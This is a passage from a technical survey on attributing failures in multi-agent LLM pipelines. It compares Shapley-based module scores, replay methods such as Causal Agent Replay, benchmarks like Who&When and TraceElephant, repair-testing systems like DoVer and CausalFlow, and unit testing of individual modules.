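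A reader therefore can't tell from the name "Shapley" what a researcher measured. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which presents a method for training teams of agents, introduces the full formula but rejects it as requiring too much computation. It instead masks one agent in a recorded run and leaves the others in place. In the running example, this would give scores of 1, 0 and 0.

The full calculation is practical when there are very few modules. *AEL* (2026) describes an agent with a planner, tools and a memory, which have only eight combinations. It defines a combined score that gives 50% of the weight to the Shapley value, 30% to the result of replacing one module at a time, and 20% to direct measures such as the share of retrieved memories that proved useful. The choice of these weights also affects the ranking. The main version of the agent doesn't use them and gives each module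 an equal share of the credit.

### Scoring steps in Causal Agent Replay

Unlike the features in the running example, which all belong to one plan, the steps of an agent's run happen in sequence, so changing one can alter all the later ones. Shah developed Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, to score such steps. It can change a run in five ways: resample an action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from some step onwards.

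The scores are based on resampling. For step k, the procedure is as follows.

1. Keep all actions before step k as recorded.
2. Have the same model choose the action at step k again from the same context.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run, and calculate confidence intervals for the share and the difference.

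Shah's refund example shows how much resampling can exaggerate the effect of an irrelevant early step. Suppose a customer-support agent looks up an order and then, 30% of the time, wrongly decides to pay a refund. If it paid in the original run and repeats the lookup, it finds the same order but decides again, and pays in only 30% of the reruns. The lookup therefore seems to have an effect of 70 percentage points, the same as the decision. If the agent repeats only the tool call that follows the decision, it pays every time, so the tool call's effect is zero.

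Shah chooses the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero, which in the example is the decision. He calls this the point of commitment, the last point at which another draw could have rescued the run.

Which step the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent notices its mistake just before the tool call in 10% of cases. With 20 reruns, this small effect would usually be too uncertain to count, and the rule would select the decision. With 200 reruns, the effect would be clear, so the rule would select the tool call, even though repeating the decision prevents far more refunds. A developer should therefore look at the size of every effect, not just the selected step.

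The rule also selects a single step even when two together caused the failure. For such cases, Shah's software estimates Shapley values by keeping some steps as recorded, redrawing the others, and measuring how often the outcome is bad. It samples random orders of the steps and pairs each with its reverse to reduce the variance of the estimates. It remeasures any combination that recurs, because reusing the old result would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

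Shah tested both methods on small artificial models whose causes he knew. In a model with three steps, of which only the middle one mattered, the rule identified the middle step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for a third. The three values added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

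That total implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Each step's correct value is half the total, or 0.455, so the estimates were close. The single-step effects, by contrast, are 0.91 for the earlier step, because repeating it redraws both steps, and 0.70 for the later step, because repeating it redraws only that step. Their sum far exceeds the total, and the rule would attribute the failure only to the later step.

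These tests show that the software calculates what it should in simple cases, but Shah didn't validate it on real agents with known causes. His refund example is a demonstration with simulated tools. Steps in a real agent can depend on each other, unlike the independent steps in an artificial model. If the software redraws an early step but keeps a later one as recorded, the agent may pay a refund for an order it never looked up. The number of reruns also grows quickly. For the 44-step run from ReplayRCA, 50 random orderings of the steps with 20 continuations per combination would take 45,000 reruns.

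### Total and direct effects

The effects in Causal Agent Replay are total effects, which include everything that later steps do differently in response. A direct effect is what remains if the later steps stay as they were. In the refund example, if a researcher changes the decision but keeps the recorded tool call, the customer still gets the money, so the decision's direct effect is zero even though its total effect is large. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which adopts Shah's five kinds of change, describes the same pattern for steps in general that matter only because they change what a later step chooses.

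Total effects are usually more useful for choosing where to intervene, since a developer who corrects the decision also wants the tool call to change. Direct effects help trace how an error spreads. For example, a researcher might corrupt MetaGPT's requirements document but keep the architect's design as recorded. If the program still passes, the requirements probably affect the code only through the design, and a check on the design might also catch errors in the requirements.

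Keeping later outputs fixed is simple when they are fields in a document, but harder for an agent whose later actions also depend on chance. Shah notes that isolating a direct effect would require both versions of a run to use the same random draws, which is difficult once their texts diverge, and leaves the problem for future work. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) shows how to split an action's total effect into a part that passes through later agents' actions and a part that passes through changes in the environment. The method relies on a formal model of agents acting in a shared environment, which developers of LLM pipelines seldom have.

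Causal Agent Replay keeps the recorded history but not the random draws, so its scores measure how often runs with the same beginning fail, not what would have happened in one particular run. According to *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), most studies that remove parts of agents keep neither the history nor the random draws, but describe their results as if they had kept both.

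### Scoring modules in CapaBench

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for whole modules. Its benchmark, CapaBench, uses an agent with four modules. The planning module divides the task into subtasks, the reasoning module works out what to do next, the action module carries it out, and the reflection module looks for the causes of failures.

By default, the small model Llama3-8B does all four jobs. To score another model, Yang and colleagues assign it every combination of the four jobs, including none, which gives 16 versions of the agent. They then apply the Shapley formula, with v(S) as the success rate when the new model does the jobs in S. They tested nine models this way on more than 1,500 tasks. The scores depend a lot on the task, as the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show.

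| Tasks | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Gain over Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.038 | 0.131 | 0.442 | 0.042 | 65.4 points |
| Operating system | 0.078 | 0.458 | 0.071 | −0.008 | 59.8 points |

The four scores in each row add up to the gain, apart from rounding. In mathematics, about 44 of the 65 points come from having Claude choose the actions. In the operating-system tasks, most of the gain comes from Claude's reasoning.

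These scores measure the effect of changing the model in a slot, so they don't show which output decided any particular task. They are also an uncertain guide to how much a module matters, because they depend on the two models being compared. Claude's low score for planning in mathematics could mean that planning hardly matters there, or that Llama3-8B already plans well enough. Scores can also be negative. On ticket ordering, using the much larger Llama 70B for actions scored −0.275, and the agent's success rate fell from 19.9% to 1.6% when that model filled all four slots.

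Yang and colleagues tested how much the default model matters by replacing it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the robot-cooperation tasks. They counted how many pairs of tested models stayed in the same order. The share was 92% for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 50% of pairs, so the reflection scores say little beyond one particular default. (They give the overall share as 85.18%, although the mean of the four is 77%.)

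They also used the scores to choose a different model for each slot. In online shopping, this combination succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. In mathematics it reached 83.8%, which was worse than using Qwen2.5-32B in all four slots (86.6%). Each score came from agents that contained only the tested model and Llama3-8B, so the scores can't predict how well two stronger models will work together. Adding the highest mathematics score for each slot, 0.781 in total, to the default's 18% success rate gives about 96%, well above the 83.8% the combination reached.

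### What an importance score leaves out

Every score depends on the replacement values. If {R} is the only minimal failing set when outputs are deleted, as in the earlier example, R gets 1 and the others get 0 on all four scores. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* compares this dependence to a result from research on the internals of single models. In that research, 73.2% of pairs of analyses that differed in choices such as the kind of replacement gave opposite conclusions about a claim about a model.

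A feature's Shapley value also depends on which other features are included. Suppose the plan also contained a code example in Python, and the coder wrote Java only if L, D and the example were all wrong. R's Shapley value would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, although nothing about R had changed. Its responsibility would still be 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* notes that degrees of responsibility are meant to be comparable between models of a situation, while its own Shapley-based score only compares players within one model. A developer therefore shouldn't compare Shapley values from two pipelines with different numbers of features.

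Halpern and Pearl see this kind of dependence as an advantage of their definition of causation, because it lets people argue about which model describes the situation better. Readers can have that argument about importance scores only if researchers report their choices with the scores, including the tasks, the replacement values and the baseline.

Very different patterns of failure can also produce the same average. A feature with a CAM score of 0.25 might cause failure on its own in a quarter of the problems and have no effect in the rest, or it might belong to one failing pair in every problem. In the first case, the developer needs a check on that feature and should find out what those problems have in common. In the second, an error in the feature causes failure only if its partner is wrong too, so checking either one would be enough.

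Finally, CAM's scores measure how much damage an error would do, not how often it occurs, so a feature can score high even if the pipeline rarely gets it wrong. Suppose the planner gets only R wrong in 1% of its plans and both L and D wrong in 8%, with no other errors that make the program fail. R has the highest score in the table at the start of this section, but getting both L and D wrong causes eight of every nine failures. To decide which feature to improve first, the developer also has to count how often the planner makes each error.

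## Finding the deciding step in a single failed run

Importance scores summarise many runs, but a developer often starts with one failed run and wants to know which step made it fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a scorable task in which a model reads the log of a failed run, then names the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs that three human experts labelled.

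### Three definitions of the deciding step

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as *AgenTracer* does, as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success. An error by agent i at step t of a run τ qualifies if Δ(i, t) = 1, where

Δ(i, t) = 1 if τ fails and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ succeeds, and 0 otherwise

and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the run with that action corrected.

The definition imagines a corrected run in which everything before step t stays the same and all later actions adjust so that they are correct. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in the run the deciding step, even if it was harmless, because correcting it produces a run with no mistakes, which succeeds. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts instead chose the most serious one.

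Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, a method for tracing errors in reasoning and coding, use real continuations. They replace step j and rerun what follows. The root cause is

k = min { j : some replacement for step j makes the rerun succeed }

Under this formula, the replaced step doesn't have to contain a mistake. A correct but brief instruction qualifies if a more detailed one would have prevented a later error.

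Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. Their dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs, and the deciding step is

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

If a later module is meant to catch a mistake, the run is recoverable until that module misses it, so the deciding step is the missed check.

A longer version of the running example separates the three definitions. The user again wants each name once, in order of first appearance.

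| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An orchestrator forwards the user's request to the planner, word for word |
| 2 | The planner restates the task as "return each name once, in alphabetical order" |
| 3 | The coder writes a program that follows the plan |
| 4 | A reviewer, who has the original request and can send the program back, approves it |
| 5 | The orchestrator submits the program, and the tests fail |

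Under the Who&When definition, the deciding step is step 2, the first mistake. Under HPFA's formula, it is step 1 if adding "do not sort the names" to the forwarded request would have prevented the planner's error. Under TraceElephant's definition, it is step 4, because the reviewer could still have prevented the run from failing.

Neither continuation-based formula works well when applied literally, because the same LLM call can give different outputs. HPFA only analyses tasks that the same model has also solved at least once, so some first step can lead to a correct answer and its formula would always return step 1. TraceElephant's formula tends to return too late a step, because an agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing its mistake, and failure becomes strictly inevitable only after an irreversible action or at the end of the run. Chen and colleagues' annotators therefore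 had to judge which recoveries were reasonable to expect given the system's design.

A more practical measure is how far each step lowers the chance of success. Suppose the planner restates the task correctly 90% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of wrong programs, and the coder always fixes a program that comes back. The chance of success is 96% before the planner writes, 60% after its mistake and 0% after the reviewer's approval, so the approval causes the larger drop. If the reviewer catches only 20% of wrong programs, the figures are 92%, 20% and 0%, and the planner's mistake causes the larger drop. The deciding step therefore depends on how reliable the reviewer usually is, which a single trace can't show.

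Researchers don't always distinguish between these definitions. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the target as the step where the failure becomes unrecoverable, while *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the earliest error whose correction would make the run succeed. Both papers evaluate their methods on Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, so they use the same labels despite describing the target differently.

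### How well models do by reading

The Who&When experts also labeled the runs by reading them, without rerunning anything. They spent 84 hours on the labels, were unsure about 15 to 30% of them, and settled those by discussion. Of the 184 runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and can exceed 100 steps.

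Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, and by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best result for naming the exact step was 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones, compared with 19.1% and 4.2% for choosing a step at random. Naming the agent was easier, with a best result of about 55% on both sets.

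Part of the problem was that the model miscounted steps. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *DoVer*, GPT-4o gave a step number past the end of the log in 20.6% of the short runs and 13.8% of the long ones. Accuracy more than doubled when they numbered the steps in the log.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. The table combines its results with the earlier ones.

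| Who chooses the step | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole log with numbered steps | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and the experts' guidelines | 45.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages in the last three rows correspond to smaller samples of 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on the long runs by a single run.

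Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activations of small open models. For Qwen 7B, a simple classifier trained on these activations found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. They conclude that the activations contain more information about the error than the models' answers do. But only the classifier learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap may reflect the experts' labelling habits.

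Models that miss the labelled step often come close. Deng and colleagues tested three recent open-weight models on all 184 runs. When the models read the whole log at once, they named the exact step in 15 to 18% of runs and came within one step of it in 46 to 47%. Deng and colleagues' own method, which first maps how each step uses earlier ones, raised exact matches to 49 to 53% and matches within one step to 55 to 57%. Much of its advantage therefore comes from telling neighbouring steps apart. This can matter in practice, as with the decision and the tool call in Shah's refund example.

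Missing information also makes the deciding step harder to find. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. TraceElephant records both. In its tests, a model reading the whole trace found the labelled step in 28% of runs, compared with 16% when it could see only the outputs. A model that could search the trace found the step in 30.3% of runs, and in 33.3% when it could also rerun the system from suspected steps.

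That small gain may understate what reruns add. The labels in TraceElephant come from experts' judgement, so if a rerun reveals a better answer than the label, the benchmark counts it as an error. Chen and colleagues report that their annotators' first, independent labels agreed only moderately to substantially on the deciding step.

In Magentic-One, the search method found 52% of the errors in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most failures in this system begin in the early steps, and early planning errors often have no visible effect until much later.

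### What injected errors give away

Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs whose labels don't depend on an expert's reading. *ReCast* (2026) reports that each one started as a successful run into which one error was injected, and was kept only if it then failed. The step with the injected error is labeled "decisive". This method uses the breaking experiment to produce labels, so a harmless error can be labeled "decisive" if the run fails by chance.

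Models do much better on these runs. Deng and colleagues tested the three simple ways of reading on 300 of the text runs and got 64 to 72% exact-step accuracy. Their own method reached 76 to 80%. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that its method reached 88.5% on Who&When Pro, but only 27.1% on TraceElephant, where the errors arose naturally.

The injection itself probably explains much of this difference. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined runs from the two systems in Who&When Pro that record their reasoning, ALFAgent (which plays text games) and smolagents. A classifier that was given the reasoning of only one step at a time picked the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs. It couldn't have used the error's effect on later steps, so it must have relied on something about the injected text. In ALFAgent, the injection also left no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step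 with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

These two systems account for 3,587 of the 6,257 text runs, or 57%. A high average on Who&When Pro may therefore be weak evidence of performance on natural errors. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

### The last-step shortcut

A simpler shortcut is to name the last step every time. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that this is right 67 to 96% of the time on their own collection of runs, SILENT-Bench. (This is the range that Canale and Soulis cite. It comes from labels that a replay procedure and a convention produced, not from human annotators.)

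In SILENT-Bench, an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers, and the final state of the database determines success. To find the deciding step, Naagarajan and Streif first apply the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. They then look for the agent's earliest change to the database after which those actions can no longer produce that state. For example, the agent may make such a change when it cancels the wrong booking.

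Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a confirmed deciding step. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still reachable. For these, the label is by convention the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end of the run. The last-step rule scores well because of this convention, but its accuracy falls to near chance on the 66 confirmed cases.

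Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how far a method f beats the best rule that looks only at position:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

Here A_pos is the accuracy of always choosing the first, middle or last step, whichever does best. On the runs where the agent gave up, the methods tested were no more accurate than this baseline. Several published systems still clearly beat it on other data.

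The shortcut is much weaker on other benchmarks. *RecordRoute* reports that always naming the last step is right in 29.1% of Who&When Pro runs and 2.3% of TraceElephant runs. On *CatchBench* (2026), which uses the 126 short runs from Who&When, the figure is 0.8%, or one run. A method's raw accuracy doesn't show whether it used the content of the runs, but a developer can compare it with the accuracy of position alone using only the published labels.

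### Testing a diagnosis with DoVer

Ma and colleagues also reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs and considered 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine runs, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents shared the fault, as when the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist and the agent clicked an unrelated one. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones.

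Their system, DoVer, treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. It works in four stages.

1. An LLM splits the log into attempts. Each begins when the agents make a new plan and continues until they replan.
2. For each attempt, an LLM names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
3. An LLM turns this hypothesis into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions for another agent.
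4. The system restores a checkpoint at that step, makes the edit, and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times.

DoVer counts a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns but made little progress. The hypothesis is partly confirmed if the agents made clear progress but succeeded in fewer than two reruns. An LLM judges progress against milestones from a human solution. All other cases are undecided, usually because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

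| Tasks | Edits tested | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

GAIA and AssistantBench contain questions that require web research or other tools, and GSMPlus contains school math problems. DoVer confirmed or refuted about 30 to 60% of its hypotheses, depending on the tasks.

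The success rates are shares of reruns, although the paper's introduction describes them as shares of failures recovered. Most failed GAIA and AssistantBench tasks received several edits with three reruns each, so the share of tasks with at least one successful repair could be higher.

The rates also include any runs that would have recovered without the edit. Ma and colleagues compare DoVer with two methods that add criticism at the end of a run, neither of which repaired any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. But this comparison doesn't measure how often a rerun would succeed without the edit. Chance could matter most on GSMPlus, where the agents had solved 91% of the problems at the first attempt and might have solved many of the rest at the second.

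On the two harder sets, the successes were concentrated in some of the edits. If every rerun had the same 17.6% chance of success, about 8% of edits would succeed at least twice in three reruns. In DoVer, 15 to 16% did. Either those edits worked, or those runs recover easily from that point regardless of how the message is edited.

In one convincing refutation, the LLM had blamed a failure on the web agent not finding a file. The agent had already opened it, so telling the agent to open the file again changed nothing. But a refuted hypothesis can also be partly right, because a correct repair can fail if the run contains a second error. For example, DoVer's rule would clear R in the run where all three features are wrong.

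### Testing every step with CausalFlow

DoVer tests only the steps that an LLM already suspects. CausalFlow tries its three proposed replacements at every step before the final answer. Its Causal Responsibility Score is

CRS(sᵢ) = maxₖ 𝟙[the run succeeds after replacing sᵢ with proposal k]

The score doesn't distinguish a repair that always works from one that worked once. If several proposals succeed, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

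| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired | How the outcome was determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | running the tests |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | LLM prediction |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | LLM prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | LLM prediction |

(One appendix lists GSM8K among the executed tasks, but the main text and two other appendices describe predictions. The MBPP counts are also inconsistent, with 523 passes and 488 failures among 947 tasks.)

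For the programming tasks, replacing a faulty program needs no placebo rerun, because the original program would fail the same tests again, but it does need a comparison with simply asking for a new program. Bonagiri and colleagues report a similar comparison. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its whole answer and rewrites it, repaired 80.3% of failed MBPP runs, almost twice CausalFlow's share. CausalFlow made smaller changes, so its repairs show more about what was wrong. But on the only tasks where the researchers ran the repaired versions, finding the responsible step first didn't produce more repairs.

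CausalFlow repaired more than Self-Refine on the other three benchmarks, where the outcomes were predictions. The comparison is also uneven because CausalFlow's repair prompt includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly, and Self-Refine's published prompts don't. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. The share hardly changed on GSM8K and rose on MBPP. Web questions often have short answers, so a "correction" to an early step can easily contain the answer.

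The researchers also checked 30 predicted repairs by hand on each of the two web benchmarks. They could judge 22 and 29 of them, and agreed with 90.9% and 86.2% of those. The predictions there were mostly reliable about whether the repaired trace contained the right answer. Whether the agent would have produced that trace is unknown, because the researchers didn't let it continue from the repair.

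On GSM8K, the repairs mostly undid damage from CausalFlow's own logging. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its reasoning in labelled steps, which lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

### Comparing a failure with a success

Testing every step of a long run takes a lot of compute. HPFA narrows the search by running the same task up to eight times and pairing a failed run with a successful one of similar length. An LLM matches equivalent steps in the two runs and maps which steps depend on which. The search then works backwards from the successful run's answer to the latest point that both runs share. It repairs the failed run's steps after that point one by one, and moves further back if none of the repairs works.

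The formula requires the earliest repairable step, but the search may return a later one because it starts late in the run and stops at the first repair that works. Returning a later step is arguably better, since the earliest repairable step is always the first step of the run.

After five rounds, HPFA found a successful repair for 64.6% of failures on the math benchmark MATH500 and 53.4% on the coding benchmark KodCode. The failure-tracing model from *AgenTracer* reached 27.3% and 11.5%. All these failures come from tasks that the failing model can sometimes solve, so luck probably contributes to every method's score. The gaps between methods are therefore better evidence than the scores themselves.

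Most of the gain came from pairing the failed run with a successful one. Without the map of dependencies, the method still reached 54.9% on MATH500. On GSM8K, where runs had only about eight steps, it scored higher without the map (81.4%) than with it (76.9%). Zhu and colleagues found that the map helped more as runs got longer. The method can't analyse tasks that the model fails in all eight attempts, and those may be the failures a developer most wants to understand.

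### When several repairs work, or none

In the five-step trace above, a developer could save the run by clarifying the forwarded request, correcting the plan, replacing the program or having the reviewer reject it. In general, an error that passes through several modules could be stopped at any of them. If agents try four strategies and each fails for its own reason, repairing any one could also be enough. The rule that the earliest error counts would select the first attempt, even though it is no more responsible for the failure than the fourth.

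The choice among working repairs therefore depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants to know where the wrong idea came from would choose the planner's error, one who wants to know which safeguard failed would choose the reviewer's approval, and one who needs a quick fix can take whichever repair works most reliably. ReplayRCA and Causal Agent Replay both allow for this, and Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs. A method that must return a single step leaves out these alternatives, so a list of the tested steps, with success rates for the repair and the placebo, would be more useful.

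A failed run may also have no deciding step in its trace. The agents in SILENT-Bench that gave up could still have succeeded from their last recorded state, so they failed because of an action they never took. In other runs, the agents lacked a tool. Three of DoVer's undecided cases stayed unsolved until Ma and colleagues gave the web agent a way to scroll to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDF files. After that, edits to the orchestrator's messages were enough to solve all three.

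## How attribution compares with testing each module alone

To avoid rerunning a whole pipeline dozens of times, a developer can test its modules one at a time. In the running example, this means giving the planner a set of requests and checking its plans, then giving the coder a set of correct plans and running its programs. These unit tests measure how often each module does its job correctly, while attribution measures how much the final answer depends on that module's output. The two can disagree because a later module may make up for a wrong output, or may need something that a correct output doesn't contain.

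### What a unit test needs

A unit test needs a fixed set of inputs and a way to score the outputs. For a module in the middle of a pipeline, the inputs are normally reference outputs for the modules before it. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for agents that research academic questions, defines this precisely for a pipeline with three stages, π, ρ and σ. In the complete pipeline, each stage uses what the earlier stages really wrote:

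T = π(Q), E = ρ(Q, T), R = σ(Q, T, E)

Here Q is the question, and T, E and R are the plan, the evidence and the final result. (The second stage has some further inputs, which these formulas leave out.) In the isolated test, reference outputs, marked with a star, take the place of the earlier stages' work:

T = π(Q), E = ρ(Q, T\*), R = σ(Q, T\*, E\*)

The gap between a stage's two scores shows how much earlier errors lower its performance. The isolated score alone applies only to inputs like the reference ones. A coder may write a correct program from every correct plan in the test set, but that doesn't show what it will do with a plan that names both Java and a Python dict.

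A coder module is simple to score because its programs can be run against tests. Plans are harder to score because most tasks have several good ones. If the reference plan uses a dict, a plan that uses a list and a set of the names already seen won't match it, even though it would work just as well. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) give the example of a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that puts the landing on Mars. It would score higher on ROUGE, a common measure of overlap with a reference text, than a correct summary in different words. They recommend writing several references for each item.

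They also give a formula for the number of items a test needs:

n = z² m(1 − m) / ε²

where m is the expected score, ε is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A module that is right about 80% of the time needs roughly 246 items for a margin of five percentage points.

### The four possible combinations

A module can pass or fail its test, and changing its output may or may not change the final result. All four combinations can occur in a pipeline like the running example.

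| | Changing the output changes the result | Changing the output makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Module fails its test | The planner asks for alphabetical order in R. Correcting R makes the program pass. | The planner writes "Java" for L, but D still names a Python dict. The program passes with or without the correction. |
| Module passes its test | A module lists every number in a problem correctly, as instructed, but not how the numbers are related. Adding the relationships makes the run pass. | The planner writes "Python" for L. Corrupting L alone leaves the program working. |

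When R is wrong, both methods lead to the same repair. When only L is wrong, the unit test finds a real fault, but fixing it won't raise the pipeline's pass rate unless D is sometimes wrong too. The list of numbers is the hardest case for a developer who relies on unit tests, because every module passes but the run still fails.

*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which LLM agents write code for scientific imaging, gives an idea of how often test results and final results diverge. The paper sorts the tasks by whether the model's plan was correct and whether its functions passed their unit tests. The published percentages for Claude-4.6-Opus correspond to these numbers of successful tasks.

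| | Functions passed | Functions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan correct | 5 of 7 | 8 of 22 |
| Plan incorrect | 1 of 6 | 3 of 22 |

A quarter of the tasks whose functions had failed their tests still succeeded. In the complete pipeline, the agent could see that a program had crashed or produced a poor image, and revise it over several rounds. But two of the seven tasks failed even though both the plan and the functions had passed.

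The plan seems to matter more than the functions. The success rate was 44.8% with a correct plan and 14.3% with an incorrect one, compared with 46.2% when the functions passed and 25.0% when they failed. These figures come from grouping tasks by whether the plan or functions were correct, without changing either. Easy tasks probably lead to both better plans and better final results, so the plans may not account for all of the difference. To find out, a researcher could give the agent a correct plan for the 28 tasks where its own was wrong and rerun them. The groups are also small. For five successes in seven runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 92%.

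### Why module scores don't simply multiply

If modules worked independently, a developer could predict a pipeline's accuracy from its unit tests. With four modules that are each right 95% of the time, the prediction is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or 81%. *AppCopilot* (2025), which is about agents that operate mobile phones, describes the accuracy of a modular system in this way, as approaching the product of its modules' accuracies.

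The calculation assumes that a run succeeds only if every module is right, that the modules' errors are unrelated, and that each module is as accurate in the pipeline as in its test. Errors are often related, since a confusing request may cause errors in several modules at once. If all four modules failed on the same 5% of tasks, the pipeline would succeed 95% of the time. If no two failed on the same task, it would succeed 80% of the time. These are the highest and lowest possible success rates if the other two assumptions hold. A pipeline that does better than 95% must therefore be recovering from some of its errors, and one that does worse than 80% must be losing accuracy in a way the unit tests didn't measure.

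Small errors in the module scores also compound. By the formula above, measuring a score of 95% to within two points takes about 456 test items. Even then, the four true values could all be 93% or all be 97%, so the pipeline's predicted accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 89%. A developer would need very accurate unit tests to distinguish a real gap between prediction and result from measurement error.

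*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that plan household tasks for simulated robots, includes an early comparison using LLMs. One module turns an instruction such as "cook food" into a formal goal, and another turns the goal into a sequence of actions. Li and colleagues tested the second module twice, once with the reference goal and once with the goal the same model had written.

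| Model | Success with the reference goal | Success with the model's own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 42% |
| Cohere Command R | 16% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 models | 32.1% | 26.5% |

All 15 models did worse with their own goals. The share of action sequences that the robot could carry out fell much less, from 40.4% to 37.7% on average, because a robot can often carry out a plan for the wrong goal. A unit test that checked only whether the actions were possible would have missed most of the decline.

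These models are long out of date, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. Another result from the same benchmark is more lasting because it concerns how outputs fit together. In this test, the model defined what each action requires and what it changes, and a standard planning program used those definitions to look for a solution. In one task, the program found a solution using either the reference definitions or GPT-4o's. But it found none when Li and colleagues combined GPT-4o's definition of plugging in a device with the reference definitions for walking and switching on.

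The reason is that GPT-4o made two errors that cancelled out. Its definition of plugging in left out devices that have a switch but no plug. The reference definition of switching on required the device to be plugged in, but GPT-4o's didn't, so the omission did no harm. A unit test would have marked both of GPT-4o's definitions as wrong, and a developer who corrected only one of them would have broken a working pipeline.

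Testing one definition among otherwise perfect ones can therefore make a model look worse than it is in practice. When Li and colleagues replaced only the reference definition of plugging in with a model's version, the planning program solved 9% of the relevant tasks about the states of objects. With a complete set of definitions from GPT-4o, it solved 71.9% of all tasks in that category. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the second includes tasks that don't involve plugging in, but a gap this large fits the explanation.

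Researchers found the same problem before LLMs. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an example from *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), in which an image-captioning system wrongly detected a computer in a picture of a teddy bear with glasses. When the researchers corrected the list of detected objects, the caption got worse, because the system now described a person who wasn't there. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) says such cases happen because learned models lack explicit specifications of what they do. Ordinary software modules have these specifications, so a developer can improve one module without affecting how the others work.

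### Losses between modules: the decomposition tax

A pipeline can also lose accuracy when every module follows its instructions. Bu and colleagues measured such losses with the mathematics pipelines described earlier. They varied only whether the later stages could see the original problem (the full version) or just the previous stage's output (the strict version). The difference is the decomposition tax:

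TAX = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

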